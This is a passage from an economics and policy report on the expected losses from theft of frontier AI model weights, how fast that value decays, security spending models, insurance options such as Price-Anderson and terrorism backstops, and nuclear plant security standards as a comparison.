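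Profit from a model falls less than its price, because the cost of running models falls too. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold yearly decline in that cost to better algorithms alone. But the cost of running the newest models rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, so a thief needs more and more computing power to use a stolen one.

### Expected loss over a model's life

Suppose that a theft T years after training costs V₀e^(−δT), where V₀ is the initial loss and δ is the rate at which it decays. (This δ has nothing to do with the δ in Bono's model.) The half-life is then ln 2/δ. Thefts arrive at a rate of h a year, so the chance that nobody has stolen the model by year T is e^(−hT). If only the first theft matters, the expected loss over the model's life is

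∫ V₀e^(−δT) × he^(−hT) dT = V₀ × h/(h + δ)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and ignores interest. With no decay, the fraction equals 1, because someone eventually steals the model and the loss is as large as ever. With fast decay, most thefts come too late to do much damage.

The table uses the invented private loss of $10 billion and h = 0.3. Here h is the rate of successful thefts if we assume every attempt in the example succeeds.

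| Basis for the half-life | Half-life | Expected private loss over the model's life |
|---|---|---|
| Usage on Vercel | 6 weeks | $0.5 billion |
| Price falls 10-fold a year | 3.6 months | $1.2 billion |
| Price falls 5-fold a year | 5.2 months | $1.6 billion |
| Invented | 6 months | $1.8 billion |
| Price falls 1.7-fold a year | 15.7 months | $3.6 billion |
| Invented | 2 years | $4.6 billion |

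Value may also fall all at once. If the model kept its full value for four months and then lost it entirely when a free equivalent appeared, the expected loss would be about $950 million.

These figures are for a single model, but a developer keeps producing new ones. Suppose it finishes a model every six months, each with an initial private loss of $10 billion and a half-life of six months. A theft of the newest model would cost $7.2 billion on average, so the expected loss would be 0.3 × $7.2 billion, or $2.2 billion a year. With a new model every two months, the expected loss would be $2.7 billion a year. Both figures are fairly close to the $3 billion a year in the static example when every attempt succeeds. If each new model is as valuable as the last, rapid obsolescence is therefore a weak argument for a much smaller yearly security budget.

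### When the harm to others lasts longer

In the invented example, the externality ratio of 9 compares the losses from a theft on the first day. Suppose now that the private loss halves every six months but the external loss halves only every two years. Over the model's life, the expected private loss is $1.8 billion and the expected external loss is $41.8 billion. The effective externality ratio is

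γ × (h + δ of the private loss)/(h + δ of the external loss)

or about 23.

Better security raises this ratio further, because the thefts that still happen come later on average, when the developer has less to lose. If h were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the ratio would be about 33. If the two half-lives were swapped, the ratio at h = 0.3 would fall to 3.5.

The next table shows how this changes spending. It assumes that the developer pays once to protect a model for its whole life, with 0.3 attempts a year, v = 0.8, a class I breach function and an α of 1 per $100 million.

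| Half-life of private loss | Half-life of external loss | Best for the developer | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | $299 million | $1.20 billion |
| 6 months | 2 years | $299 million | $2.36 billion |
| 2 years | 2 years | $663 million | $2.46 billion |
| 2 years | 6 months | $663 million | $1.37 billion |

The difference in half-lives also makes protection more urgent for the developer than for everyone else. If a defence arrives six months late, the developer loses about half of its potential benefit, while everyone else loses only about 16% of theirs. After a delay, the developer may see little point in finishing the work, even though most of the benefit to others is still available.

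The gap is widest for old models. After two years, a theft would cost everyone else $45 billion, 72 times the $625 million it would cost this developer. A developer that counted only its own losses might leave the weights of a retired model on a poorly guarded server. But a model that nobody uses is cheap to protect, because the developer can delete it or keep the only copy offline.

### Does the harm to others fade?

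The two-year half-life is an assumption, and evidence on open-weight models suggests the harm added by a theft fades much faster for some uses, such as criminal hacking. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year, so after that a criminal may need neither a stolen model nor a data centre.

A criminal could also realistically use an open model instead of a stolen one, because open models often have weak safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software exploits and refused fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models did.

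Victims are no safer when an attacker uses a free model instead of a stolen one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models gives defenders less time to prepare. If companies stopped publishing strong open-weight models, stolen weights would stay dangerous for longer.

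Better defences are a more welcome reason for harm to fade. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that open models may be the only affordable way to provide some of these defences on billions of devices.

However, a fix helps only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users. Hospitals and factories with old equipment may take years to install fixes, if they can install them at all.

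Other harms may hardly fade as the model ages. A state that uses a stolen model to speed up its own AI research keeps that progress after the model is out of date. Breaking an old encryption method still reveals messages collected before everyone switched to a safer one. Protecting people against a new pathogen also takes longer than updating software against a new attack.

A small part of the harm can therefore account for most of the total over a model's life. Suppose that $60 billion of the invented $90 billion external loss halves every six months and the other $30 billion halves every five years. The expected external loss over the model's life is then $31 billion, and two-thirds of it comes from the part that declines more slowly. With a private half-life of six months, the effective ratio is about 18. Knowing which harms last is more useful for setting a budget than finding one average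 half-life for all of them.

### Protection that outlasts the model

One model's weights lose value quickly, but the methods used to train it can improve several later models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an important advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models caught up twice as fast in each era as in the one before. They acknowledge that their choice of models was subjective, and three eras allow only two comparisons. If the pattern is real, training methods are worth protecting for longer than any one model's weights, but not for as long as they used to be.

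Secure buildings, trained staff and monitoring systems can protect many models in succession. Suppose that a measure cuts the rate of successful theft from 0.24 to 0.12 a year. If it protects only one model, whose value halves every six months, it saves the developer about $680 million in total. If it also protects a new model every six months, it saves about $870 million every year. The developer should therefore compare the cost of durable defences with what they save over all the models they will protect, and be wary of expensive defences that it can't reuse for later models.

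*The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) adds this kind of durability to the Gordon–Loeb model. It treats security as an asset that wears out or becomes obsolete at a rate ρ (δ in the paper). A dollar of the asset costs r + ρ a year, where r is the interest rate. The firm should keep buying until the last dollar reduces expected annual loss by exactly that much. In the original model, the last dollar has to reduce expected loss by a whole dollar within the year, as if everything the firm bought became worthless at the end of it.

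For class I with β = 1, the best amount of the asset to own is

[√(αvL/(r + ρ)) − 1]/α

In the invented example with v = 0.8, if interest is 8% and the defences lose 20% of their value a year, the developer should own defences worth $826 million. These durable defences cost about $231 million a year, compared with $390 million in the static model, and they cut an attack's chance of success to 9%, compared with 16% in the static model.

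The comparison assumes that a dollar spent on durable equipment protects as well as a dollar of yearly spending, but equipment cannot replace the staff who watch for intruders. Krutilla and colleagues cite a study in which running costs made up about 45% of IT spending.

The 1/e bound still holds in this model as a limit on the yearly cost of the asset, which should not exceed 37% of the yearly expected loss. The value of the asset itself should not exceed that limit divided by r + ρ, which is about 1.3 times the yearly expected loss with the figures above. A developer can therefore spend more than a year's expected loss on a lasting defence without breaking the bound.

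Krutilla and colleagues assume that defences lose between 10% and 33% of their value a year, a range they call illustrative and base on how often organisations replace IT equipment. Defences against attackers who use rapidly improving AI may lose value faster, while a thick wall or a physical limit on outgoing data may last much longer.

When defences become obsolete faster, the firm should own fewer of them. Its yearly cost may still rise at first, because it has to replace them more often. To justify a data centre, the developer therefore needs to know how long it will keep out the attackers it was built to stop, not just how long it will last.

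### The value of waiting

Some later versions of the Gordon–Loeb model use real options, a method for valuing the freedom to postpone a decision until more is known. Waiting can be worthwhile when a purchase is hard to reverse.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a secure facility costs $5 billion and that the developer considers only the next ten years. If its models stay well ahead, the facility will save it $1.2 billion a year. If free equivalents appear quickly, it will save only $200 million a year. The two cases are equally likely, and the developer will know which is true after one year. Building now saves $7 billion on average, for a net gain of $2 billion. If the developer waits, it will build only if its models are staying well ahead, and the remaining nine years of savings will then leave a net gain of $5.8 billion. Waiting therefore gains $2.9 billion on average, compared with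 $2 billion for building now, so the developer should wait.

Society may need to act sooner than the developer. If the facility saved society as a whole ten times as much as it saved the developer, it would be worth building in either case. Waiting would not change the decision and would lose the first year's savings, which average $7 billion. The developer's reluctance to commit would then be another cause of underinvestment, separate from the size of its yearly budget.

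The case for waiting also weakens once the economic model includes theft, which is even harder to reverse than construction. A developer can sell or repurpose a building it no longer needs, but it can't recall stolen weights. Krutilla and colleagues suggest that leasing equipment may be better than buying it when technology improves quickly. Leasing monitoring hardware and other standard equipment would let a developer protect its current models without having to predict what it will need in ten years.

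### Attacks that come in bursts

Attacks often come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a flaw in widely used software. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* represents this with a Hawkes process, in which each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely. In its main example, the rate starts at 27 attacks a year. Each attack adds 9 to the rate, and half of that increase disappears within about 17 days. This produces about 61 attacks a year on average.

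The firm can change its spending at any time, and its existing defences lose value at about 20% a year. The best policy is to spend more during a burst and less between bursts. This is up to 15% better than the best constant rate of spending for a firm that starts with almost no additional security, but less than 3% better for one that starts with strong defences.

Most of that gain comes from knowing the correct average number of attacks, not from reacting to clusters. A firm that ignored clustering but knew the correct average would do at most 0.6% worse than the best policy when starting with no additional security. A firm that assumed only 27 attacks a year would do between 8% and 11% worse. A developer with limited time for modelling would probably benefit more from a better estimate of the average number of attacks than from a detailed account of their timing.

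The percentages don't transfer directly to model weights. The firm in the example faces dozens of attacks a year and loses an average of $10,000 per breach, so it can suffer a breach and then spend more to limit later losses. A developer whose best weights are stolen has already suffered most of the damage. A developer can still respond to a burst of failed attempts, for instance by temporarily cutting the number of people and machines with access to the weights, which is much faster than building a new facility.

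## Whether losses from model theft can be insured

Even the best security budget leaves some risk. In the invented example with v = 0.8 and a class I breach function, the developer spends $390 million a year on protection and still expects to lose $490 million a year to theft. It can bear that risk itself or pay an insurer to take it.

### How a premium is built

A premium covers the claims an insurer expects to pay, the cost of holding enough capital to pay claims if they are higher than expected, and expenses such as inspections.

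Suppose an insurer covers a million drivers, each with a 5% chance of a $10,000 claim in a given year. It expects to pay $500 million. If accidents are independent, the total hardly varies, and $10 million of extra capital covers any excess in all but a few years in a million. If investors want 6% a year more than safe assets pay (an invented figure), holding this capital adds 60 cents to each driver's $500 premium.

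Now suppose the insurer sells a single policy against a theft that has a 1-in-200 yearly chance and would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is again $500 million, but the insurer needs funds for the full $100 billion. At the same 6%, the premium is about $6.1 billion before expenses, or 12 times the expected loss. Doubling the chance of theft to 1 in 100 would raise the premium only to $6.6 billion, because most of it pays for capital.

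The same capital can back several unrelated risks. If the insurer sold ten such policies and the thefts were independent, $100 billion would be enough unless two thefts happened in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. Each premium would then fall to just over $1 billion.

Even a much smaller policy may be a poor purchase. After the developer in the invented example spends its $390 million on security, the chance of theft is 4.9% a year, and insuring the whole $10 billion private loss would cost about $1 billion a year. At that rate, a developer with logarithmic utility would buy no cover if it were worth $100 billion, and would insure only about $1.8 billion of the loss if it were worth $15 billion.

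### Model theft and the conditions of insurability

Most lists of what makes a risk insurable go back to one that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) condenses his criteria into six, including a premium that both sides can accept and the absence of intentional acts or moral hazard. For model theft, the main difficulties are how often losses occur, whether they are independent of each other, how large the largest loss could be, and moral hazard.

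Insurers can't measure the frequency of theft from past claims, because there are no confirmed thefts, but this need not stop them from offering cover. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report had estimated one per 20,000. Trout adds that insurers can test AI systems cheaply by attacking them. For theft, such tests would help insurers estimate v but would help little with t.

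A bigger problem is that losses may not be independent. If five developers each had a 4.9% yearly chance of theft and the thefts were independent, the chance of two or more in a year would be about 2%. But if every theft came through a flaw in software they all used, the chance of all five losing their weights together could be 4.9%. A single theft could also produce many claims. If criminals used a stolen model against a thousand hospitals, the hospitals' own insurers would face a thousand related losses.

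An insurer can cap its loss with a policy limit, but victims bear any harm above that limit. In the earlier heavy-tailed example with a = 1.5, the average external loss is $90 billion. A policy that paid up to $100 billion per theft would cover only 44% of that average.

Moral hazard means people take less care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers control it by checking the customer's precautions and making the customer bear part of each loss. An insurer that collected the details of a frontier developer's defences would itself become a target for spies.

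The think tank CSIS reports a similar diagnosis for generative AI in general. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which found that AI fails three of Berliner's criteria outright. Two are the maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, meaning that the customer knows far more about the risk than the insurer. (CSIS gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.)

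### The developer's own loss and its liability

Insurance for the developer's own losses would cover lost sales and the cost of investigating the breach and rebuilding systems. An insurer can easily verify the repair bills, but the value of a lost lead over competitors is harder to verify because the developer would have to show how long the lead would have lasted without the theft.

A policy could avoid that argument by paying a fixed sum for any confirmed theft. The German reinsurer Munich Re already sells AI cover that pays when a system's performance drops below an agreed level. But the policy would not pay for thefts that stayed secret, so a developer that suspected one would have a new reason to look for evidence.

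Liability insurance covers only what the developer legally owes to other people. In the earlier example where victims recover 7.5% of the external loss, the developer expects to pay them $6.75 billion after a theft. A liability policy could cover that amount. The victims would bear the other $83.25 billion, because the developer would not owe it to them.

Victims could also insure themselves. Insurance would help a hospital recover, for example, but the developer would not pay the hospital's premium and so would gain nothing from lowering it.

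### What policies cover now

Since March 31, 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required new and renewed standalone cyber policies to exclude at least those state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Secretly copying a model may do neither at the time, so this minimum wording would not clearly exclude the theft. But it could exclude a later attack in which a state used the stolen model to shut down a power grid, leaving the grid's customers without cover.

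Unclear policy wording can lead to expensive disputes. In 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and Western governments blamed Russia's military. Insurers of the drug company Merck refused to pay, citing an exclusion for warlike acts. Merck won at trial and again on appeal in 2023. According to CSIS, the dispute was over roughly $1.4 billion, and the parties settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. A claim for stolen weights could raise the same question of who the attacker was, with less evidence to answer it, because a careful thief would not damage the computers.

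Exclusions for AI are newer. CSIS cites a press report from April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of American insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A hospital that sued a developer over an attack with a stolen model would have to allege that AI was used.

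Standalone cyber policies still cover security breaches involving AI, according to CSIS. But the law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing cyber cover, often by revising definitions in ways a customer might overlook. It adds that a customer can hold several policies and still have a loss that none of them covers.

The available cover is also small. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is 3% of the private loss in the invented example, and specialist AI insurers offer at most $50 million per customer. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. A captive can set money aside in an orderly way, but the developer still bears the whole loss unless the captive buys reinsurance.

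Some experts expect this shortage to pass. CSIS cites the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber insurance. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think coverage in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. That might cover many developers' own losses. For the most extreme harms, they too look beyond ordinary insurance to government support, an insurer owned by the developers, or catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

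### Does insurance raise security spending?

An insurer that could observe a developer's security and price the risk accurately would charge less whenever the chance of theft fell. In the invented example, a fully insured developer would then still spend $390 million on security, because each extra dollar spent would reduce its premiums by as much as it would have reduced its losses without insurance.

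If the insurer couldn't see how secure the developer was, a fully insured developer would have no financial reason to buy any security. The chance that an attack succeeds would stay at 80%, and the insurer's expected payout would be $2.4 billion a year instead of $490 million. Leaving a fifth of the loss with the developer would help a little, because the developer would then spend $119 million on security.

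Trout argues that insurers can add to existing incentives as well as preserve them. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for doing so, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread. American workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers liable and their insurers sent in safety engineers. Trout adds that even a crude premium based only on a developer's size would discourage some risky activity, because the developer would pay more as it grew.

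Trout wrote this post while a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but discloses that the research predates the job. AIUC would gain if policymakers accepted the argument, so the record of cyber insurance is a useful check on it.

That record is poor. CSIS summarises a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, did not consistently enforce their security requirements, and arguably financed ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms. A thief could also demand a ransom for not publishing stolen weights, and an insured developer might be quicker to pay. Trout accepts some of the criticism, and describes insurers supplying lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the customer so that the findings couldn't become evidence of negligence. But Trout replies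 that insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously and to insist on basic controls such as multi-factor login. Those controls stop many ordinary criminals, but they would add little at a company that already has them and fears a foreign intelligence service.

Insurance can also change the number of attackers. Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017), in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, model many firms facing attackers who keep entering until attacks are no longer profitable. The firms are risk-averse, so without insurance they spend more on security than risk-neutral firms would. Fairly priced insurance removes their fear of a large loss, so they spend less on security. This attracts more attackers, which raises the risk for every firm.

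In their first numerical example, a breach costs a firm 110. Without insurance, each firm spends about 33 on security and has a 20% chance of a breach. Fairly priced insurance lowers that spending to about 29 and raises the chance of a breach to 26%. The firms are still better off because they no longer bear the risk.

A monopoly insurer could then create what Massacci and colleagues call the insurance trap. Any firm that dropped its policy would face the extra attackers drawn in by the other insured firms, so it would pay more to stay insured. In the same example, the monopolist could charge about 41 for cover that costs it 29 in expected claims, leaving the firms worse off than if nobody sold insurance. The monopolist has no reason to demand more security, because a safer world would make its product less valuable. This contradicts the hope that an insurer covering every firm will protect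 them.

The model fits frontier developers only loosely. Massacci and colleagues deliberately leave out targeted espionage, and they assume there are so many firms that no single one affects the number of attackers. A developer that was already risk-neutral would also have no extra caution to lose. As in the model, though, an insurer's profit doesn't depend on the harm to outsiders unless someone is liable for it. Trout expects AI risks to depend less on clever adversaries than cyber risks do, but model theft depends entirely on them.

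### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Nuclear power presented the same problem in the 1950s, because a rare accident could cost more than any operator or insurer could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes reactor owners accept all liability to the public for an accident and give up most of their legal defences after a severe one. In return, the law caps what they owe. The table shows who pays, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

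| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's private insurers | Up to $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor | Up to $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Beyond about $16.3 billion | Congress decides whether and how to pay | No set amount |

The average site paid about $1.5 million for the first layer in 2025, only 0.3% of the sum insured, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

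The second layer avoids most of the cost of capital, because the owners pay only after an accident. Keeping $15 billion ready would cost $900 million a year at the 6% used above. But collecting the full amount would take almost seven years, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year.

Claims have never reached the second layer. The largest set, from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, came to about $71 million. Supporters describe the scheme as a reliable source of compensation that costs taxpayers little. Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners don't pay for damages above it. The Congressional Research Service notes that damages to the public from the Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

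CSIS doubts that the scheme would transfer easily to AI. Reactors are few and in known locations, whereas a faulty model can cause losses at thousands of companies at once. According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

The objection is weaker for theft in one respect, because only a few companies hold frontier weights. But a pool with so few members is also fragile. Five developers would each have to pay $18 billion to cover a $90 billion loss, perhaps just as the theft was wrecking the whole industry's finances. Proving that the scheme covers a claim would also be hard. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and a theft that nobody detected would be harder to certify than a radiation leak.

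Under the American terrorism insurance programme, created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers must offer terrorism cover and pay the first part of any claims (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Above a threshold, the government pays most of the rest and recovers some or all of the money through surcharges on later premiums.

Carpenter and colleagues focus more on the programme's yearly exercise, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and insurers estimate what it would cost them. The estimate for one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, was more than $240 billion. They propose a similar exercise for AI disasters. It would be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. It would improve estimates of how much harm a stolen model could do, but not of how likely the theft is.

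### Compulsory insurance for developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of the nuclear scheme for AI. If a frontier model caused a catastrophe, or easily could have, only its developer would be liable, even without proof of carelessness. The law would cap the liability and require the developer to insure against it.

Trout argues that a liability cap need not weaken the incentive to take care, because bankruptcy already caps what a developer pays when it can't cover all the harm it causes. Requiring such a developer to carry insurance for well over its worth would therefore make it bear more of the harm than it does now. In the invented example, a fully liable developer worth $40 billion spends $880 million on security. It would spend $1.45 billion, the social optimum, if it had to insure the whole $90 billion external loss at a premium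 that tracked its security.

Insurance would also correct for developers' over-optimism. The developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger, and insurance would make it pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own. Trout expects insurers to pool their money for risks this large, which would remove the price competition that weakened cyber insurance. The pool could then fund research and inspect developers without losing customers to a less strict insurer.

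Such a pool would be close to the monopoly in Massacci and colleagues' model. To address this, Trout proposes regulating premiums or letting developers form a mutual insurer. Because its customers would own it, a mutual would have little reason to exaggerate the threat to them.

Insurance capacity is the harder problem. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers reduce their activity without making them more careful, but even $200 billion is 12 times what the whole Price-Anderson scheme can pay. The smaller $90 billion policy in the invented example would still cost about $6.4 billion a year, of which only $1.4 billion is expected loss.

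Theft raises two further difficulties. First, the law would have to make the developer liable for harm done by a thief. Price-Anderson is a precedent, because it covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage while nuclear fuel is in transit. Second, making the developer exclusively liable would release its cloud providers and contractors from liability, even though their weak security may have let the thief in. The developer could demand better security in its contracts with them, but a small contractor could not repay a loss of this size.

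*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends a narrow, deep mandate over a broad, shallow one. An insurance requirement would fit that advice if it applied only to the few developers whose stolen models could cause a catastrophe. To be useful, it would also have to forbid insurers from excluding attacks by states.

### The government as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against losses that no private insurer could cover. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a risk-based fee for each training run.

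The government can charge less than a private insurer because it can tax or borrow after a disaster instead of holding capital beforehand, though this passes the risk to taxpayers. In a yearly version of the invented example, it could charge only the expected external loss, which would be $4.4 billion if the developer spent its usual $390 million on security and $1.4 billion if it spent $1.45 billion. The developer would therefore spend an extra $1.06 billion on security to save $3 billion in fees.

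Setting the fee requires an estimate of the chance of disaster. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Answers score higher when they turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of respondents rate a risk as high when the group had predicted 15%, those who said "high" score well. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to be honest too.

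Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests making the rewards large enough to outweigh this incentive, or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Under the second approach, a developer could gain by exaggerating the risk from its rivals. Developers could also all gain by agreeing to understate the risk, so Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. Most respondents would be independent experts.

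The experts can answer honestly and still be wrong, because few of them would know how well a particular developer guards its weights, and they wouldn't learn what the developer keeps secret by being paid more. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The design also lacks a clear way to reward developers for preventing theft. Trout criticises the fees the government once charged nuclear plants, which depended only on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it more safely. Yet the proposal recommends basing the AI fee on computing power. It mentions individual fees but doesn't explain how the survey would be used to distinguish well-guarded developers from careless ones. Two developers that trained equally large models would pay the same fee based on computing power, even if only one protected its models well. To improve security, the fee would have to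 depend on an inspection of each developer's defences.

By 2026, Trout preferred a mutual insurer that developers would form voluntarily, with compulsory cover through a joint insurance pool as the fallback. The mutual's members would know more about one another's weaknesses than any government survey could discover, if competitors let its inspectors in.

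## Who pays for defence against foreign states: nuclear plants and defence contractors

A government that insures developers pays only after a theft, but it could also pay beforehand by guarding the weights itself or funding the developers' defences. In the invented example, deterring a capable state under class I costs $7.2 billion a year more than keeping criminals out, and the developer would not spend that out of self-interest.

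Defence against other countries is a public good, and most countries pay for it out of taxes. Guards at a data centre are only partly a public good. They protect one company's property, and that company can pay them, but in the invented example nine-tenths of the harm they prevent would fall on other people. The company also keeps the profit from the model and decides how exposed the weights are, since it chooses where to store them and how many people can access them.

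In the Congressional Budget Office paper *Homeland Security and the Private Sector*, Farmer (2004) distinguishes between internalising the cost of security, so that businesses and their customers pay, and socialising it, so that taxpayers pay. The two can overlap, as when American airlines pay a fee towards the government's screening of passengers and taxpayers cover the rest. Nuclear plants and defence contractors, which foreign states have reason to attack, divide the cost in different ways.

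### Why reactors need not withstand an enemy state

In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected that Cuba might bomb them. He wanted the regulator, then the Atomic Energy Commission, to consider that danger over the reactors' whole planned life, through 2011. The commission refused, and in September 1967 it made its refusal a general rule.

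10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), exempts applicants for a reactor licence from providing measures specifically against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The rule is still in force, and a parallel rule, *Attacks and destructive acts*, gives the same exemption to applicants who use a newer licensing route.

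Siegel sued. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit set out the commission's three reasons. A private company could not predict how an enemy would attack or design a plant to survive it. The country had always left defence against such attacks to the military and shared the cost among all citizens. The relevant information was largely secret, so a public licensing hearing was the wrong place to discuss it. The commission added that the danger to a reactor was like the danger to any other vital structure, "a risk that is shared by the nation as a whole".

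The court upheld the rule. It found that Congress had expected applicants to prove their plants secure against their "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might send in 1984. The court decided only what the commission was allowed to do. It did not rule on whether taxpayers should bear the cost, or whether a company that builds near a hostile country should pay more than one that builds elsewhere.

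Two of the commission's reasons apply less well to model weights. No reactor building can withstand every modern weapon, but RAND thinks proven technology is enough to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. The rule also concerns attacks on the plant and does not mention theft. According to the court, Congress did want private owners to keep nuclear materials secure against loss or diversion. Nuclear material is a closer comparison for weights than the reactor is, because a thief can carry it off and use it elsewhere.

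### The attack that operators must withstand

Reactor owners do have to defend against armed attack, up to a limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the Atomic Energy Commission, sets that limit by defining a "design basis threat", the most severe attack that a plant's own security force must be able to repel. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) explains that the regulations describe the attackers in general terms, while classified documents specify details such as their weapons.

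*Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, from the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, describes the attackers a nuclear plant defends against as a well-trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives. They may have help from an insider and may use vehicle bombs on land or water. The plant's owner pays for the guards, barriers, alarms and staff screening needed to stop them.

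The NRC reads the 1967 rule narrowly, so that it doesn't excuse owners from defending against terrorists, who would seem to be "other persons" under the rule. The Congressional Research Service quotes the NRC's view that the rule was mainly about attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. On this reading, the owner's duty depends more on what the attackers can do than on who sent them. The same approach would be useful for AI, because a developer often can't tell whether an intruder works for a criminal group or a state.

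### How the line moved after 2001

In April 2003 the NRC raised the design basis threat to the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat under existing law. Because this standard is based on what guards can do, the threat that owners must defend against can be smaller than the one that exists. Critics said the NRC should have used the worst attack that intelligence agencies considered credible.

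In 2005, Congress gave the NRC 12 factors to consider. The resulting 2007 rule assumes attackers who are willing to die, may split into several teams and may combine a vehicle bomb with another assault. It leaves out attacks by aircraft, which the NRC considered the responsibility of the military and other federal bodies. The NRC also rejected a proposal to surround plants with steel beams and cables, though since 2009 it has required that new reactors can survive the crash of a large airliner. Also in 2009, a staff proposal to assume better-equipped attackers failed when the commissioners split 2–2.

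The owners had a reason to argue for a weaker definition of the threat, because a stronger one would cost them more. Danielle Brian of the watchdog group POGO told Congress that a 2006 report by congressional auditors, GAO's *Efforts Made to Upgrade Security*, detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" on the definition (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*). Brian was arguing for tougher rules, but the owners' incentive is clear.

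There are only rough figures for what owners spend:

- The industry said that it had spent $1 billion on improving security after 2001, according to CorpWatch's *Conflict of interest may hurt nuke security*.
- American Action Forum, a think tank, cites an estimate of 9,000 guards at 61 plants. It puts pay for the 5,190 whom the industry employs directly at $272.2 million a year.
- Idaho National Laboratory's *Physical Security* puts the cost of protecting plants at about 7% of the total cost of generating power, half of it for labour.

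The money and the tests made plants harder to attack. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that by 1998 the NRC had staged mock assaults at 57 plants and that 27 of them had failed to stop a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. In recent years, 5% to 10% have failed. So v against a defined attacker fell from almost one half to a tenth or less. Lyman probably has little reason to exaggerate the improvement, since he directs nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long campaigned for stronger security. But these figures cover only the attack that the NRC defines, so they can't be used to estimate v against a stronger one.

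In April 2026 the NRC decided to phase out, by 2028, the mock attacks that it leads, after which owners will run them while the NRC observes (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) says its new inspection programme has the same basic goals but needs about half the resources.

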